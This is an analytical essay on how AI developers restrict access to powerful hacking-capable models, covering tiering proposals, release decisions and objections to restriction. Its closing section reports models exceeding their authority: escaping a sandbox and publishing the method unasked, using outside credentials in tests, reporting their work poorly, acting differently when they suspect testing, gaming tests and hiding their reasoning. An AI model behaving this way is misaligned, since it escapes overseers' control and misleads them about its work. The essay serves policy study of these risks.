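A developer that decides case by case may treat similar models differently, so several people have proposed general schemes. One of these, differential access, aims to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiers for open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers for every kind of AI system.

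| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | Broadest access | Narrowest access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential access | Hacking ability | The developer | Open to all, with active promotion to defenders | A few chosen defenders |
| Özcan and colleagues | Open weights | Developers, with outside evaluators defining safety thresholds | Downloadable weights | Weights withheld |
| Toh and Jain | All AI systems | Preferably a safety institute or standards body | Anonymous use and open weights | Vetted organisations, with every use logged |

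Differential access takes three forms, depending on how risky an ability is. A developer promotes access to low-risk abilities, for instance by offering early use and financial incentives to companies that protect infrastructure. It manages access to medium-risk abilities by checking users' identities and controlling what each user can do. A vetted researcher, for instance, might be able to generate exploits under monitoring. It denies access to the most dangerous abilities by default, with exceptions for a few defenders.

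The choice depends on the defender as well as the model. A telecommunications company with a strong security team might be given a tool that would be unsafe to give to a small business. A security company could use the tool on behalf of important organisations that lack the staff to use it securely. Under the strictest arrangement, the model's operator could run simulated attacks for other organisations, so that they learn their weaknesses without having access to the model.

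The main argument for this approach is that a developer who considers only misuse will overlook the harm of denying defenders access. Attackers may steal a strong model or use an open one that is slightly behind. If defenders have neither, withholding leaves them worse protected against the attackers who matter most. But the approach is laborious, because someone has to assess each defender, build controls for different users and keep checking that the controls work. This favours large organisations that are easy to assess.

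Özcan and colleagues want developers to release weights only with credible evidence that the risks are under control. They accept that openness helps research and spreads the technology, but object to treating it as good in itself. Their evidence for the economic benefits is indirect because it comes from studies of open science and ordinary open-source software. They also point out that licences may not prevent misuse, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

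The weak point of a tier system is enforcement. Özcan and colleagues note that no common standard prevents one company from publishing a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. If only careful developers joined, the system would change which company publishes such a model first. It might still delay publication by several months, depending on how far behind the other open models are.

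Toh and Jain name their tiers after what people use the systems for: learning, exploration and frontier work. An assessor scores a system on its capability, autonomy, domain of use, and declared purpose and safety record. The system goes in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A tutoring program that could also run for long periods with authority over outside systems would therefore not count as a learning tool. They also set a ceiling above the top tier, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system.

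Advocates of withholding would keep frontier weights closed because testing the published model is a poor guide to the versions people make from it. In one case they cite, researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter open model for under $200 of computing. The model's owner may have spent far more on that training, but an attacker needs only the $200 and the hardware to run the modified model.

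Toh and Jain's four criteria do not include the cost of causing harm. This keeps the tiers stable when inference gets cheaper, but, as with OpenAI's Critical threshold, a cheap attack may count the same as one that only a government could afford. They also describe the top tier as systems "at or near the frontier". If a regulator applied that description literally, a dangerous model would drop to a lower tier as soon as a better one appeared, despite being just as dangerous. They prefer to set this boundary by testing for dangerous capabilities, which would avoid the problem.

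### Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 was close to denial by default. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set no date for a general release. It said the model was too good at hacking to release widely. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model produced a working exploit for part of the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, against less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested only one of the browser's layers of defence, and the successes mostly relied on two flaws that Mozilla has since fixed, so the 72% figure doesn't mean the model could take over a user's computer that often.

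Attackers' costs were part of the case for withholding. Understanding AI explains that a well-funded group could already break into most systems, but the expert labour required made many of them too expensive to be worth attacking. Anthropic later wrote that models of this class make attacks "substantially easier and cheaper to commit". It was therefore worried that its own model would lower the cost of attacks, which people who discount expensive dangers usually treat as fixed.

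By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. As far as it knew, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

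One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and described the safeguards as "now robust enough". In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Axios noted how quickly this followed the original decision in April. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the unsolved problem was precision, since on 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that stopped attackers without obstructing legitimate work. The safeguards it released were deliberately broad and blocked most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as a wide range of security work. Anthropic estimated that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders still could not tell what had improved in a week, or whether Anthropic had decided to accept more false alarms.

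For biology, Anthropic gave two reasons for the breadth. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. An attacker with a laboratory and trained staff already has most of what highly risky research needs, so the model's price would be a negligible obstacle. Anthropic took attackers' resources into account and concluded that they made the model more dangerous.

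Then, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic under export-control rules to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, and restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. By September, anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

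Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) keeps that arrangement, and organisations apply for Mythos through separate programmes for security and life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks neither confirms nor rules this out. If attackers made 50 of every 1,000 requests that Fable 5.1 blocked, the 450 that Fable 5.2 still blocked could include all 50 or only some of them.

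### Astra and Argon

In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a public version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and it reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI said it did this because Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its framework. The definition of that threshold doesn't include the attacker or the attacker's costs, so costs weren't part of that reason, even though the remedy was to restrict access.

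In its announcement, OpenAI said it planned to widen access through Daybreak, its security-work programme, which had already restricted access to an earlier cyber model. The restrictions seem to have remained in some form, since Anthropic listed "GPT-6 Cyber" separately from GPT-6 Astra for a hacking test when it compared models in November.

Google's restriction was much shorter. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence, and promised to release it soon. An AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), states that Google was withholding it from the public for now. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reports that Google planned to give access to trusted defenders first, followed by paying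 developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan.

The defenders' head start lasted 13 days. On 13 October Google opened the model to developers, businesses and ordinary subscribers, according to Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026). Until the end of November it charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the standard price. The discount suggests that Google was not relying on price to keep attackers away.

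Two weeks is long enough to scan a large program for flaws, but often too short to fix them and get the fixes to users. For longer-term protection, Google restricts what the public model will do. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on the day of the general release. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that, in Google's own tests, the model refuses to write exploits or help with biological weapons. Three layers of checks examine the request and its context, look for disguised requests, and monitor the model's reasoning as it works. If the checks fail, a skilled attacker would pay a few dollars per million tokens to use the model. Google also admitted more defenders to its Fairwind Program, which had provided the early access.

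### Objections to restricted access

Limited access may leave defenders who don't receive it less safe. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members, so if 200,000 need the tools, it left out about 99.9% of them.

Limited access can also protect people who don't have it. When a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, and Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Companies whose software is obscure or written in-house benefit less, and Carlini and colleagues expected cheaper models to make such software worth attacking. Even for popular software, finding more flaws doesn't immediately protect anyone, because they must still be checked, reported and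 repaired, which Anthropic describes as the bottleneck.

A developer can also share a model's findings without sharing the model. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside Anthropic's verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code and monitors it as it changes. The customer gets a list of flaws instead of unrestricted use of the model. This arrangement helps defenders most if the product can confirm that customers have a right to examine the code they submit, because an attacker could use the same list.

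The harm to a defender who is denied access also depends on which models attackers can use. If no attacker can use a comparable model, the defender is no worse off than before the developer built its model. Once a rival publishes a comparable model, attackers can use it, and a defender who is still denied access has to face them without the best available tool. The case for restricting access therefore weakens as comparable models spread, and a developer that keeps its restrictions unchanged for a year is probably keeping them too long.

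Leicht makes a broader objection in *Cut Off*. He expects security worries, scarce computing and American policy to concentrate access among rich American companies. Each new user of a large model needs computing that someone else could have used, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy. He thinks falling prices don't solve this, because they make last year's abilities cheap while a defender may need this year's. He also thinks the restrictions will slow innovation and leave some countries poorer and less safe than others.

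Events since June support his worry about nationality. Anthropic had just invited members from more than 15 countries when the government's order arrived, and when access to Mythos 5 was restored, it went to American organisations. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations in September. Nationality is a crude test for misuse because it excludes a hospital in Lyon but not a criminal group in Ohio. The test makes more sense if the government is mainly worried about foreign states, which can set up companies that pass ordinary vetting, although they can also set up such companies in America.

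Leicht proposes that allied countries offer cheap energy to American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. A model supplier that broke the agreement would lose the energy. He concedes that Washington could still order a company to cut off foreigners, but expects companies with expensive foreign data centres to lobby against such an order. Strengthening defences would also help, because the security case for restricting a model is weaker when there are fewer flaws to exploit.

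Critics also suspect that developers cite safety to cover other motives. People said this about GPT-2, and the shortage of computing power now makes it more plausible. Leicht describes Anthropic as so short of capacity that it sought computing power from its rival xAI. A company that short of capacity might have limited Mythos Preview even if the model had been harmless. Anthropic also blocks attempts to train competing models on Fable's answers, and lists this as a safeguard alongside those for hacking and biology. It argues correctly that copied models could spread without protections, but the block also protects its income.

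The best reply is that AISI independently tested Mythos Preview and found that it could complete a long simulated network attack, so the danger was real. Anthropic also said openly when it launched Fable 5 that limited capacity was why subscription plans would include the model for only two weeks at first, while it restricted Mythos 5 because of misuse. But a restriction can both save capacity and prevent misuse, and evidence of danger doesn't show which purpose determined how long it lasted. Outsiders could judge this better if a developer stated in advance what safety evidence would lead it to widen access to a model. They could then check whether it widened access when it had that evidence or when it gained new data centres.

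Commercial motives can also lead companies to release models too soon. Employees of leading companies have recently worried more about executives doing this for profit than about them withholding models for profit.

### Models that exceed their authority

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons unrelated to attackers. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models.

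Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from exceeding its authority. Suppose a model does this in one task out of 10,000, and 1,000 honest companies each give it 100 tasks a day. That produces about 10 incidents a day, however carefully the developer has checked the companies. A higher price might reduce the number of tasks, but it wouldn't make each task safer. The useful measures limit what the model can reach, require a person's approval for serious actions, or change how the model behaves.

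Anthropic had a similar worry about Mythos Preview. When researchers asked an early version to escape from an isolated computer and send one of them a message, it did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Understanding AI notes that a coding assistant with these abilities could do far more damage by accident than its predecessors, which could at worst wreck the user's own machine. Anthropic therefore had a reason to withhold the model even from well-meaning users, but Project Glasswing dealt mainly with the risk of deliberate misuse.

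Later versions seem better behaved. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, where they could complete most tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. But suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of Anthropic's other recent models, excluding the Fable 5.2 release. Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, so some of the improvement may not carry over.

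In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described internal debates about models that nobody outside the two companies could use. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous and the report gives no test results, so it is better evidence of how worried these people are than of how dangerous the models are.

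The sources gave two main reasons. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model may find ways to pass that its trainers didn't intend, including bypassing safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it. Neither problem requires a malicious user, so no estimate of attackers' money or equipment could show that such a model is safe.

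Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because the models involved were running on their developer's own computers. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That would help customers, but the company's own engineers use the models first and may give them access to valuable systems months before any release.

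Withholding a model from the public may increase the danger if the developer then treats the problem as solved. Staff might run the model on more tasks and switch off safeguards for research, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice a fault. A developer that keeps a model internal because the model exceeds its authority therefore needs a second threshold for what the model may do inside the company and when to stop training or running it.

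Attackers' means still matter to the risk that someone steals the weights. Few criminals could break into a leading AI company, but a state might. A thief would get the model without the classifiers that surround the public version. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. A delay at that stage protects the weights from the day they exist, whereas a decision about release comes when they could already be stolen.
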